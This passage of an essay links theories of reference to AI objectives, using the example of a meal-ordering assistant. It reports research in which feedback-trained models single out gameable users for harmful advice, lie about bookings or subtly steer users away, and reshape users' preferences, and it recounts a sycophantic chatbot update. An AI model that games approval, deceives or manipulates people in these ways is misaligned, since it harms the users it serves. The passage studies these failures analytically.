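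For the other 98 percent of users, as for Ana on the evening of the lentil soup, good advice also won approval, so the model's behavior met both standards. Their feedback didn't stop the model from pursuing approval with the gameable users, because the model could tell the two groups apart and earn the most reward by treating them differently. A developer who looked at the average conversation would have seen almost nothing wrong.

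The remedies the researchers tried were only partly effective. Mixing safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model trained on the filtered conversations stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. Training larger models produced the same pattern of harmful behavior.

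Williams and colleagues found that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers is enough for a model to learn to give them such answers, provided it can identify them. The experiment doesn't measure how common such people are, because the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful answers. A model could also learn to distinguish between one person's states. Ana rates answers differently on Fridays than during the week, and the assistant always has the date, so it could learn to answer her differently on Fridays.

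On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to restore the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

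A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, and in this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well.

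In this case, approval was part of both the training and the test meant to catch mistakes in the training. If the developers used Ana's ratings both to train her assistant and to check it, the Friday noodles would pass the check for the same reason that the assistant had learned to order them.

The incident is weaker evidence about what users themselves wanted. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings is uncertain. The company also judged the update by its own expectations for the model. Its account gives no figures on how many users who liked the new version later changed their minds.

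### What an assistant's behavior leaves open

The evidence suggests that training on human feedback favors assistants that behave in ways people approve of, at least where approval differs from other standards in a way the system can detect. This doesn't show that such an assistant's objective refers to approval.

Even if the assistant orders noodles every Friday, its objective could still be about Ana's stable preferences. It might mistakenly believe that if she rates something highly, she must have wanted it for years. It would then be wrong about her, much as a man who thinks Einstein invented the atomic bomb is wrong about Einstein.

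Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it answered, and it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Taken at face value, this reasoning suggests a system that cares about well-being but has false beliefs about it. The researchers are cautious, because the reasoning a language model writes out may not determine its answer. They suspect that training distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned a reward, which they compare to motivated reasoning in people. Rewards could produce either distorted reasoning or false beliefs about well-being, since a system that learned about well-being entirely from people's approval would also make mistakes in exactly the cases where approval is misleading.

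The assistant might also have no objective about Ana. It could have learned a habit of proposing noodles on Fridays, without representing whether she will like them. Or its objective might be about the stored number, as in the signal hypothesis, and it might order noodles only because it cannot alter the database.

Two experiments could distinguish these possibilities. The developers could tell the assistant that tonight's rating won't be recorded. If it is aiming at the stored number, it no longer has a reason to choose noodles, but if it is aiming at Ana's approval, it still does. They could also give it clear evidence that she regrets the noodles every Saturday. An assistant that was aiming at her stable preferences but was mistaken about them should switch to pasta, while one that aims at her approval tonight should keep choosing noodles.

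Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to the assistant's behavior. If the assistant keeps ordering noodles after seeing the evidence, it may be aiming at her approval, or it may be aiming at her stable preferences but learning poorly from evidence. The developers have to assume something about how well it reasons before they can infer its aim from its choices. If it handles evidence well in other tasks, it seems reasonable to assume that it does so here too.

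They could look inside the system instead. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, even though she calls in both. If Alice were a computer program, the version that wanted money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The version that wanted to seduce Bob would estimate it from his behavior and call if it was below a half.

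Someone who could read the program would know what Alice wanted only if its variables meant what their names suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. A researcher who examined Ana's assistant might find an internal state that becomes active whenever a five is likely, and label it "Ana's approval". But on almost every evening, her liking the proposal, her tap on the screen and the number in the database occur together, so the state could represent any of them.

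## Can a description added to the causal link pick one of them?

Ana's developers could say which aspect of her they mean. Devitt and Sterelny's own solution to the qua problem starts from a similar thought about names. Someone who introduces a name usually has some idea of what she is naming. Their hybrid theory includes that idea as a description, and the description and a causal link together determine what the name refers to.

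### Naming Nana as an animal

On this theory, the person who names Nana must at some level think of whatever is causing her experience under a general term such as "animal" or "material object". Devitt and Sterelny call this a categorial term. Nana's face isn't an animal, so someone who thinks of what she sees as an animal doesn't name the face. The theory has five steps:

1. The namer perceives something, which causes her experience.
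2. She thinks of that cause under a categorial term, perhaps without being aware of it.
3. If the term applies to the cause, the name refers to the thing of that sort.
4. If the term doesn't apply, the grounding fails and the name refers to nothing.
5. Later speakers borrow the name through a causal chain, and they don't need to know the categorial term.

The categorial term has a much smaller role than the descriptions in the older theories. "Animal" fits billions of things, so it cannot identify Nana by itself. The name refers to Nana rather than some other cat because the namer perceived her, and the term only determines which of the things in view gets the name.

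The fourth step allows for reference to fail. If a camper sees a dark shape at dusk, takes it for a bear and calls it Bruno, but the shape is a shadow, then "Bruno" refers to nothing. The fifth step keeps most of what made the causal theory attractive. People once thought whales were fish, but they still referred to whales. However, Devitt and Sterelny make an exception for words such as "pencil". According to Jutronić, they hold that someone completely mistaken about pencils couldn't use the word to refer to them, even if he had picked it up from people who could.

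In his 2025 paper, Devitt holds that the reference of ordinary names, and of a bare "this" or "that", depends fully on a causal grounding. He keeps a hybrid account for phrases such as "that cat", whose reference depends on both the speaker's perception and the word "cat". Developers rarely give an aspect of Ana its own name. They are more likely to use a phrase such as "those preferences of hers", which has the same structure as "that cat". So a hybrid account could be right about the objective they give the AI, even if names need no description.

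### Conditions for counting, and samples with foils

The philosopher Amie Thomasson developed a version with two sorts of condition. Application conditions determine when a term applies to something. On her view, "Hokusai" refers to the Japanese artist because the people who named him implicitly intended to apply the name to a human being. The second sort determines when two uses of a term apply to the same thing. These conditions help rule out time-slices, because Hokusai's friends could meet the same human being every week but could not meet the same few seconds of him twice.

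Conditions of the second sort also separate approval from preferences. If Ana gives lentil soup a five on two Tuesdays, she has approved twice, but both ratings may express one preference. These conditions don't separate a preference from a recurring craving, since the same craving can come back every Friday.

Jutronić objects that Thomasson doesn't specify exactly what the namers implicitly intended, which is the question that gave rise to the qua problem. The objection is weaker for developers, who can write their conditions down.

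Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher (2000) proposed a more detailed description for words such as "water". The speaker has several samples and several foils, which are things she wants the word to exclude. She notices some properties that the samples share and guesses that an underlying property helps cause all of those properties. If she is right, the word refers to everything with that underlying property; otherwise, it may refer to nothing. Her samples and foils may not settle a borderline case such as heavy water, but they exclude a clear liquid with a different chemistry.

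The foils rule out some candidates in Ana's case. Suppose the developers take the weekday dinners she rated highly as samples and the dinners she disliked as foils, and guess that something about Ana accounts for the difference. It can't simply be her brain or her whole body, because both were also present at the dinners she disliked. That leaves her approval and her stable preferences, and the choice between them depends on the Friday noodles. The common factor is her approval if the noodles are a sample, but her stable preferences if they are a foil, because she approved of the noodles too.

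But the developers can't learn from the ratings which list the noodles belong on. To count the noodles as a foil, they must already have decided that a craving isn't something Ana wants. That is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behavior. The hybrid theory lets the developers record that decision.

### A general form

Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, discusses a formula that the philosopher of science Stathis Psillos proposed for words such as "electron". A term refers to *x* if and only if

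*x* causes phenomena φ, and D(*x*),

where D describes how *x* is supposed to produce the phenomena. An objective about a person can have a slightly more general form:

the target is the *y* such that C(*y*, *s*) and D(*y*).

Here *s* is the source, C is a relation to the source, and D is a description. For Ana, the two conditions might look like this:

| Target | C: how *y* is related to Ana | D: what *y* must be |
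|---|---|---|
| Whole person | *y* is the individual who gave the ratings | a human organism |
| Brain | *y* is a part of her that helped produce the ratings | a brain |
| Momentary approval | *y* is an event in her that led to tonight's rating | a positive response to the proposal at the time of asking |
| Stable preferences | *y* is a set of states in her that helped cause her ratings over many evenings | dispositions to choose and endorse that persist across moods and occasions |

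Neither condition is enough alone. Only C makes the objective about Ana's stable preferences rather than someone else's. Without D, the last row would include her Friday cravings and her habit of tapping quickly when she is tired, since both influenced many ratings. D excludes them mainly through the word "endorse", since Ana doesn't endorse her craving for the noodles even though she keeps choosing them.

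Small changes in D can matter. If "a person" replaced "a human organism" in the first row, the target would depend on whether Olson or Parfit is right about animalism.

Psillos thinks the most serious problem for his formula is how much description D should include. If D includes too little, something will always satisfy it. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance they called phlogiston. If "phlogiston" had meant only "whatever causes combustion", it would have referred to oxygen, and the chemists would have been right that phlogiston exists. If D includes too much, one false detail leaves the term without a referent. Psillos trusts scientists to include the right amount. Hao doubts this, because early researchers firmly associated electrons with a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics later ruled out.

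Developers face the same choice. The description "whatever in Ana leads to high ratings" is so thin that it also covers her cravings. A much richer one, such as "a complete and consistent ranking of every possible dinner, which she would endorse in any mood", describes something that probably nobody has.

### Where do the description's words get their reference?

The hybrid theory explains the reference of "cat" by using a term such as "animal". But Reinikainen asks how "animal" itself came to refer. If it needed a further description, the same question arises about the words in that description. If it didn't, reference can sometimes succeed without a description, and the hybrid theorist has to explain why "cat" needs one.

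He adds that if early humans were like children, who learn "dog" before "animal", they could refer to the kinds around them before they could describe those kinds in more general terms. He admits that this point is less secure, since nobody knows how language originated.

One way to stop the regress is to find basic terms that people can ground without any description. Devitt and Sterelny suggested that such terms might exist, but Stanford and Kitcher knew of nobody who had made the suggestion work. Another way is to weaken what counts as thinking of something under a term. An infant might treat a dog as a single moving thing before she has any word for it, and her visual system might be mostly responsible for this. But a theory that relied on this would need to explain what perceptual states represent, so the description would no longer be the basic explanation.

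The regress is a serious objection to the hybrid theory as a complete account of reference. It matters less to developers who write "Ana's stable preferences" in a specification, because their words already refer to things and they can use them without explaining how. But the regress starts again with the assistant's internal concepts. If training gave the assistant a goal that involves a concept of preference, somebody still has to say what makes that concept about preferences rather than approval.

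### Demon cats and magnets

A second objection is that people can name something while badly misdescribing it. Kripke, commenting on an example of Putnam's, imagined discovering that cats are demons planted by a magician. He was inclined to say that this would show that cats are not animals. If people had originally named cats as "that animal species", the hybrid theory implies instead that the discovery would show that there have never been any cats.

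Richard Miller, who defended a purely causal theory, argued that medieval scientists surely referred to magnets even though they were very wrong about the underlying nature of magnets. Otherwise, they couldn't have had false beliefs about them.

A hybrid theorist can reply by choosing a more general categorial term. Demon cats aren't animals, but they might still be creatures, and medieval scientists were right that magnets were pieces of solid material. But a more general term excludes fewer candidates. Reinikainen calls a description trivial if it rules nothing out, as "thing" does, and he puts "material or physical thing" on the borderline, because it still allows a name for a tiger to refer to the tiger's stripes.

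The magnet example doesn't establish Miller's conclusion that no hybrid theory can solve the qua problem. It shows that a namer can be wrong about a thing's underlying nature, but Stanford and Kitcher only require her to guess that it has one. A scientist who thought that something in these stones explained why they attract iron was right, however strange his ideas about what it was. The demon cat example is harder to answer, because the namer's false belief is about the category that was supposed to exclude rival candidates. But the description could instead pick out whatever keeps this shape and moves about on its own, and a demon might fit that.

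Hybrid theorists can also point out that some misdescriptions seem to leave a word without a referent. People who accused their neighbors of being witches were in causal contact with those neighbors, but most of us think that "witch" refers to nobody. A purely causal theory has trouble explaining this. On the hybrid theory, "witch" has no referent because its description included magical powers, which nobody had.

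Ana's case could go either way. Suppose the developers introduce the phrase "Ana's love of low-salt food" to explain her weekday ratings, but she dislikes low-salt food and chooses it for her blood pressure. It seems natural to say that they were right that something lasting in her explained the ratings, but wrong about what it was. If the ratings had instead come from a bug that gave every low-salt dinner a five, it would be natural to say that there was no such love.

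### What ordinary people judge

Philosophers wrote these cases and judged them. Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, tested how other people judge reference. Edouard Machery and colleagues had previously found that judgments about proper names varied across cultures, which suggested that some individuals favor causal information and others favor descriptions. Genone and Lombrozo ran two experiments on concepts of natural kinds and nominal kinds (kinds that depend on a definition, such as bachelors).

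Both causal and descriptive information affected people's judgments, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two sorts of kind. The same individuals could rely on both causal and descriptive information, so a mixture of pure causal theorists and pure descriptivists couldn't explain the results. The researchers suggest that ordinary intuitions may support a hybrid theory, but leave open how the two factors combine.

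The results count against the idea that everyone is intuitively a causal theorist, but they don't specifically favor Devitt and Sterelny's theory. Another possible explanation is that words are ambiguous, and people use the causal meaning in one case and the descriptive meaning in another. Devitt holds this view about phrases such as "Smith's murderer". A woman who finds Smith's body can use the phrase for whoever killed him, relying on the description. Months later, in court, she can use it for the man she sees in the dock, and then the grounding, through her perception of him, largely determines the referent. The experiments were also about which kind a concept refers to, which is a different question from why a name refers to a whole cat rather than part of one.

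### Does the description let the skeptic back in?

Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Suppose the person has never added numbers as large as 57. The skeptic defines a function called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, plus and quus. If she meant quus, she should answer "5" when asked for 68 plus 57. The skeptic can find no fact about her past that shows she meant plus.

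Martin Kusch argued in 2006 that the qua problem prevents a causal theory of reference from supplying the missing fact, even though no aardvarks appear in the history that leads to our use of "tiger". *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas 2018) explains his example. The skeptic proposes that the name "Kripke" refers to Kripnam, who is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam afterward. A causal theorist replies that Putnam had nothing to do with the naming. The skeptic answers that if the namer thought she was naming an individual, perhaps she meant a "quindividual", which can consist of one man's earlier years and another man's later ones. The causal theorist therefore needs a description to solve the qua problem, but the skeptic can reinterpret any description he adds.

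The skeptic could do the same to a specification. Let Ana's "qureferences" be her stable preferences until the end of this year and her momentary approval after that. The developers wrote "preferences", but everything they have said and done so far fits "qureferences" equally well.

Douglas answers the skeptic by arguing that other speakers constrain how people talk by accepting some uses of a word and rejecting others, and that which uses they accept depends on the causal chain of the word's past uses. Nobody would accept "individual" as a word for something spread across two people. The same constraint applies to the namer's own thoughts, so Douglas concludes that the skeptic's reinterpretation fails.

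Jutronić objects that this explains how later speakers use a name, whereas the qua problem concerns its first use. Douglas can partly reply that, although the name is new at a baptism, the namer inherits the conditions of use of the older word "individual". The objection then applies only to the earliest words in a language, which brings back Reinikainen's regress.

A more damaging problem seems to be that people's past reactions fit "individual" and "quindividual" equally well, just as past sums fit both plus and quus. Douglas can say that people would reject the strange use when it came up, but the skeptic wants to know why that reaction would be correct rather than a change of meaning. Douglas admits that the conditions of acceptance don't imply that "individual" means any particular thing. *The qua-problem, meaning scepticism, and the life-world* (Jafarov, 2020) also defends the hybrid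 theory against Kusch. It claims that Edmund Husserl's idea of the life-world, the world as people experience it in everyday life before any theorizing, helps with some aspects of the problem.

Kusch is probably right that the hybrid theory doesn't refute Kripke's skeptic. But the skeptic's doubt applies to every word, including those in a purely causal theory. It gives no reason to think "preferences" is less definite than "plus", and engineers who rely on addition can reasonably rely on the meaning of "preferences" too.

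### Whose description counts?

Devitt and Sterelny would look at what the person who grounds the term has in mind. With an AI system, at least three parties might supply the description.

The developers are the obvious people to supply the description for an objective they write down. But what they have in mind can differ from what their words mean. Kripke described someone who sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says that Jones is raking leaves. Devitt holds that the name refers to Jones, although the speaker is expressing a thought about Smith. Similarly, an engineer might write "satisfy Ana's preferences" while thinking of the line on her screen that shows Ana's average rating. The objective would then be about Ana's preferences, even though the engineer was thinking about her approval. An assistant that learns the objective from the text can rely only on the words.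 Several developers may also have different ideas in mind, and the public meaning of the words is the only description they clearly share.

Ana supplies a description too, because she has some idea of what she is rating. If the question on the screen is "How much do you fancy this?", a five reflects her appetite. If it is "How glad will you be tomorrow that you ate this?", a five reflects her judgment about something more lasting. The wording puts a description into the causal chain at the point where Ana responds, so the developers don't have to add it afterward. But she may ignore the second question and tap five because she is hungry. That five would be a mistake under the developers' description, though it might be a good answer under hers.

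The assistant may also have concepts of its own. In Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit example, the human assessors had some idea of what they were scoring, but the network received only the case histories and the scores, not the assessors' description. Likewise, training Ana's assistant on numbers did not give it the developers' description. If the assistant acquired a goal in training, that goal depends on whatever concept it uses to select dinners.

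Borrowing might connect the two. An assistant that has learned "Ana" and "preference" from text could refer to Ana's preferences without having the developers' description, just as people who thought whales were fish still referred to whales. Whether this works depends on which of Devitt and Sterelny's examples "preference" resembles. If it is like "whale", the assistant can be very wrong about what preferences are and still have an objective about them, but if it is like "pencil", an assistant that took a preference to be any momentary urge might fail to refer to preferences at all. "Preference" seems closer to "pencil", since a sample of preferences doesn't obviously share a hidden structure and experts disagree about how to define the term.

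A developer who changes the written objective from "approval" to "stable preferences" has not yet changed the assistant. Because the assistant is supposed to act for Ana, the developer's description and the assistant's both morally ought to reflect hers, but the three may not agree.

### If "stable preferences" fits nothing in Ana

The developers might write a careful description and find that nothing satisfies it. Suppose they were wrong to think that Ana had a long-standing wish to eat less salt. They ask her on 20 mornings and 20 evenings whether she wants a low-salt dinner, and she says yes on 18 of the mornings but only 8 of the evenings. She says yes 65 percent of the time overall, but her answer depends mostly on when they ask. D requires a wish that persists across moods and occasions, and Ana has no such wish about salt.

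On a strict reading, the objective then refers to nothing, like "phlogiston", at least where salt is concerned. The assistant would still order dinner, because the internal states that training strengthened would keep working, but there would be no fact about whether the noodles or the pasta met the objective.

Putnam, however, thought a term could sometimes refer even if its description was false. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, but Putnam thought Bohr had still referred to electrons, because he would have accepted a reasonable correction and later did. Putnam called this the principle of the benefit of the doubt, and he refused to extend it to phlogiston. Ana's developers could claim the same benefit and say that by "stable preference" they meant whatever she chooses more often than not, which would make low-salt food the target. Hao objects that Putnam gives no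 clear test of which corrections are reasonable. Without one, the developers could as easily say they meant whatever she wants when dinner is near, which would make salt the target.

Iikawa and Sasaki would let later science decide. In Hao's summary, they hold that an early term refers to something if a future theory identifies it and can explain why enough of the early descriptions fitted it. A future psychology might do this for preferences, but not in time to help an AI decide about tonight's dinner.

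Hao proposes making the description exactly true by including the conditions of the experiment. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated mercuric oxide with focused sunlight and collected a gas that he called dephlogisticated air. His theory of the gas was false, but Hao argues that he referred to oxygen, largely because he had isolated it, and his method still produces oxygen. Her proposal concerns unobservable things in science, but it also applies to an assistant's objective. Ana has a disposition to choose low-salt food when someone asks her in the morning about that evening's dinner, and the developers could aim the assistant at that disposition.

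The cases differ because chemists have independent reasons to think the gas in Priestley's jar is the same gas that keeps a candle burning elsewhere. We have no comparable reason to think Ana's morning answers express what she wants and her evening answers don't. She has two dispositions, and the new description selects the morning one because the developers chose to ask at breakfast. If they don't want to make that choice for her, they could have the assistant check whether D fits before it acts, and tell Ana when it finds no settled preference about salt.

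## What if the person changes, or the target is a better-informed version of them?

Even a preference that persists across moods and occasions may not last a lifetime. Ana could love the cello at thirty and have no interest in it at forty, and both preferences could fit the developers' description of a stable preference. The developers would then have to decide whether they meant Ana at thirty or Ana at forty. This decision is harder because her assistant's actions can affect what she comes to prefer.

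*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, although the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

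### A model of a person who can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system observes the state of the world, takes an action that leads to a new state, and receives a reward. A single reward function determines the reward at every step. Carroll and colleagues replace this function with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" θ the person could be in. Her cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

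Two versions of the same person may score the same action differently. If every version she could become scores the same policy highest, the system can follow that policy. Otherwise, the model doesn't determine what the system should do until somebody decides which versions' scores count.

Suppose Ana has cello practice in her calendar every evening for the next two months. Each month, the assistant can leave the calendar alone or replace the practice with television, and Ana follows the calendar either way. She now scores a month of cello at 6 and a month of television at 2. But a month of television would change her permanently, and afterward she would score a month of cello at 1 and a month of television at 9.

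Let R(*m*, θ) be the score that Ana in state θ gives to month *m*. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θ₁ after the first month and θ₂ after the second. Three possible objectives are:

- **Initial preferences:** R(1, θ₀) + R(2, θ₀)
- **Real-time preferences:** R(1, θ₀) + R(2, θ₁)
- **Final preferences:** R(1, θ₂) + R(2, θ₂)

The assistant has four plans to choose from:

| Month 1, month 2 | Initial | Real-time | Final |
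|---|---|---|---|
| Cello, cello | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Cello, television | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Television, cello | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Television, television | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 9 = **18** |

An assistant that serves Ana's initial preferences leaves the calendar unchanged. One that serves her final preferences fills both months with television, because once she loves television, she also approves of the month that changed her.

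The initial objective matches the de re reading of "what Ana wants" (the particular things she wants now), and the real-time objective matches the de dicto reading. The de dicto reading looked better when Ana changed her mind about where to live, but the assistant had no part in that change. An assistant that can change what she wants can also do well on the real-time objective by making her easier to please.

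Over two months, the real-time objective narrowly favors the cello. Over three, it favors television, by 20 points (2 + 9 + 9) to 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases like this one, which have two versions of a person and a change that can't be undone. If the best average score the system can reach is higher after the change than without it, the real-time objective favors making the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

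Planning only one step ahead isn't a safe alternative. A reader may enjoy a clickbait headline today but trust the site less tomorrow, and a system that optimizes only for today's enjoyment will keep serving clickbait.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They count anything as influence if it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

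| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ana as she is at each step | Often rewards changing her |
| Final | Ana as she is at the end, for every step | Ignores her earlier objections, so it rewards changing her even more |
| Initial | Ana as she is at the start, for every step | Can hold her to old preferences, and can still reward changing her |
| Natural shifts | Ana as she would have been at each step without the assistant | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still reward changing her |
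| Constrained real-time | Ana as she is at each step, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic | Ana as she is now, looking one step ahead | Misses later costs and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged | One version of Ana that the developers treat as authoritative | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change her |
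| ParetoUD | Every version of Ana she could become | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective takes its name from Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every θ,

where EU is the expected total score. In other words, no version of Ana may think the assistant's policy worse than having it do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant follows one that it couldn't improve for any version without making it worse for another. In the cello example, only inaction passes, because the Ana who loves the cello scores every other plan below 12.

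An assistant serving Ana's initial preferences could, surprisingly, have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show how with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that served his initial preferences would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because every month of poetry rates highly by those preferences.

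Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each objective in five small examples. They judge that only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid bad behavior in every example. But the system sticks to its default action in all five examples under the constrained objective, and in four under ParetoUD.

Existing systems most resemble the objectives that reward an AI for influencing people. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the real-time objective. Standard training on human feedback resembles the final objective, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

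The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers, so we can't infer from them how often each objective would fail in practice. But they generously assume that the system already knows every reward function the person could have and how she moves between them, so the difficulty wouldn't go away if the assistant knew Ana better.

A defender of the real-time objective might say that it only looks bad because the scores are wrong, and that if becoming a television addict were so terrible for the Ana who loves the cello, she should score that month at −100 instead of 2. But the later Ana could raise her own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that they use the same scale. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, cites Allan Gibbard's defense of an old view that comparing how well off two people are is no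 harder than comparing how well off one person is at different times. If he is right, adding a 2 from one Ana to a 9 from another is as hard as adding scores from Ana and her brother.

### The same numbers with a different story

Now suppose Ana spends her evenings watching television, which she scores at 6, and the assistant can replace it with cello practice, which she scores at 2. After a month of practice she loves the cello and scores it at 9, while television bores her and she scores it at 1. The totals are the same as in the earlier example, with the two activities swapped. An assistant that serves her final preferences would again change her, but many people would now approve, much as they are grateful to a teacher who made them persevere. ParetoUD and the constrained objective would leave her watching television.

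Carroll and colleagues use a similar pair of cases. In one, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories until he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more of them. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an assistant can nudge her to exercise, and she is glad of the nudges afterwards. The two cases have the same states, actions and scores, but many people would stop the assistant in Bob's case and be much less sure about stopping it in Diana's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general rule based only on this structure can be relied on to choose correctly in both cases.

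The structure leaves out, among other things, what Ana thinks of the change itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference for moving from one reward function to another. Ana may want to become a keen cellist and dread becoming someone who watches television every night. A model that included these attitudes could distinguish the two stories. But the attitudes could change too, and after two months of television she might be glad that the assistant ignored her fears.

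Developers might then ask what Ana would prefer if she understood both lives. They would be using the privileged objective, with a better-informed Ana as the version that counts.

### Describing a self who does not exist

Ana's idealized self has no effect on her ratings, so a causal link can't reach her, but a description can. It identifies her as the result of applying a procedure to the actual Ana:

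target = P(*a*).

Here *a* is Ana's actual state of mind, and P is a procedure such as giving her all the relevant facts and time to think about them. The causal link still determines that *a* is Ana's state of mind and not her brother's, but the description has to specify P.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. For harder questions, an AI would take a readout of Fred's brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, add what it knew about the world, and do "something complicated" to work out his volition. Yudkowsky calls this step the dynamic. He concedes that the label guarantees nothing,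 since one could give the same name to a process that imagined a potted plant in Fred's place and decoded the waving of its leaves.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI acting for all of humanity should aim for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same thinking applies to one individual. Most of the description carries over to Ana alone, though "coherent" no longer means agreement among different people. Growing up together still matters, because Yudkowsky doesn't want to predict what someone would become by making all her decisions alone in a padded cell, so the procedure would have to model Ana's friends as well.

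The condition about the people we wish we were does the most to distinguish the idealized self from one that is only well-informed. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If the AI predicts that Fred would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, it does not count the killing as part of his volition.

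Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable it is. The procedure might find a 30 percent chance that Ana would want to move abroad.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself. She might resent getting a promotion and also resent not getting it.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain to the actual Ana. She would accept some conclusions at once and others only after years of education, and some she would never understand.

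He would let all three weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the result is too chaotic, the AI should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

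According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. It remains a useful example because it describes in more detail than most proposals what the procedure would have to do.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers had already used similar descriptions to explain what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes Peter Railton's version, in which something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. Michael Smith gave a related account of reasons for action, based on what a person's fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances.

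On these theories, the idealized self advises the actual person rather than serving as a model to copy. A fully informed Ana would not need a guidebook to Lisbon, because she would already know everything in it. But she would want the actual Ana, who is going there next week, to have one. An assistant that gave Ana only what her idealized self would want for her own use would not give her the guidebook.

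Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, traces part of the appeal to the thought that Ana's good depends on something in her. If it had no connection with her motivations, she could reasonably ask why she should care about it. A theory based on her informed desires keeps that connection and still allows for the case of the wrong box.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes his objection that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana may treasure her hour with the cello partly because she has few free evenings and doesn't know whether she will ever play well. An advisor who knows how every possible life would turn out feels no suspense. If the advisor found the cello boring, her boredom might reflect her omniscience more than what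 is good for Ana.

Rosati examines the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. To know from the inside what it is like to be a devoted cellist, Ana's advisor would have to care about music as a cellist does, but to know what it is like to be content without music, she would have to stop caring about it. She can't do both at once. If she lived one life after the other, her memories of the first would affect how she experienced the second. If she forgot the first life before starting the second, she would have nothing to compare the second with.

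This standard seems too strict for an assistant helping with a calendar, where Ana only needs a fair idea of what two months of practice or television would be like. The problem is more serious for choices that would turn her into a different sort of person, which are the choices where developers most need an idealized self.

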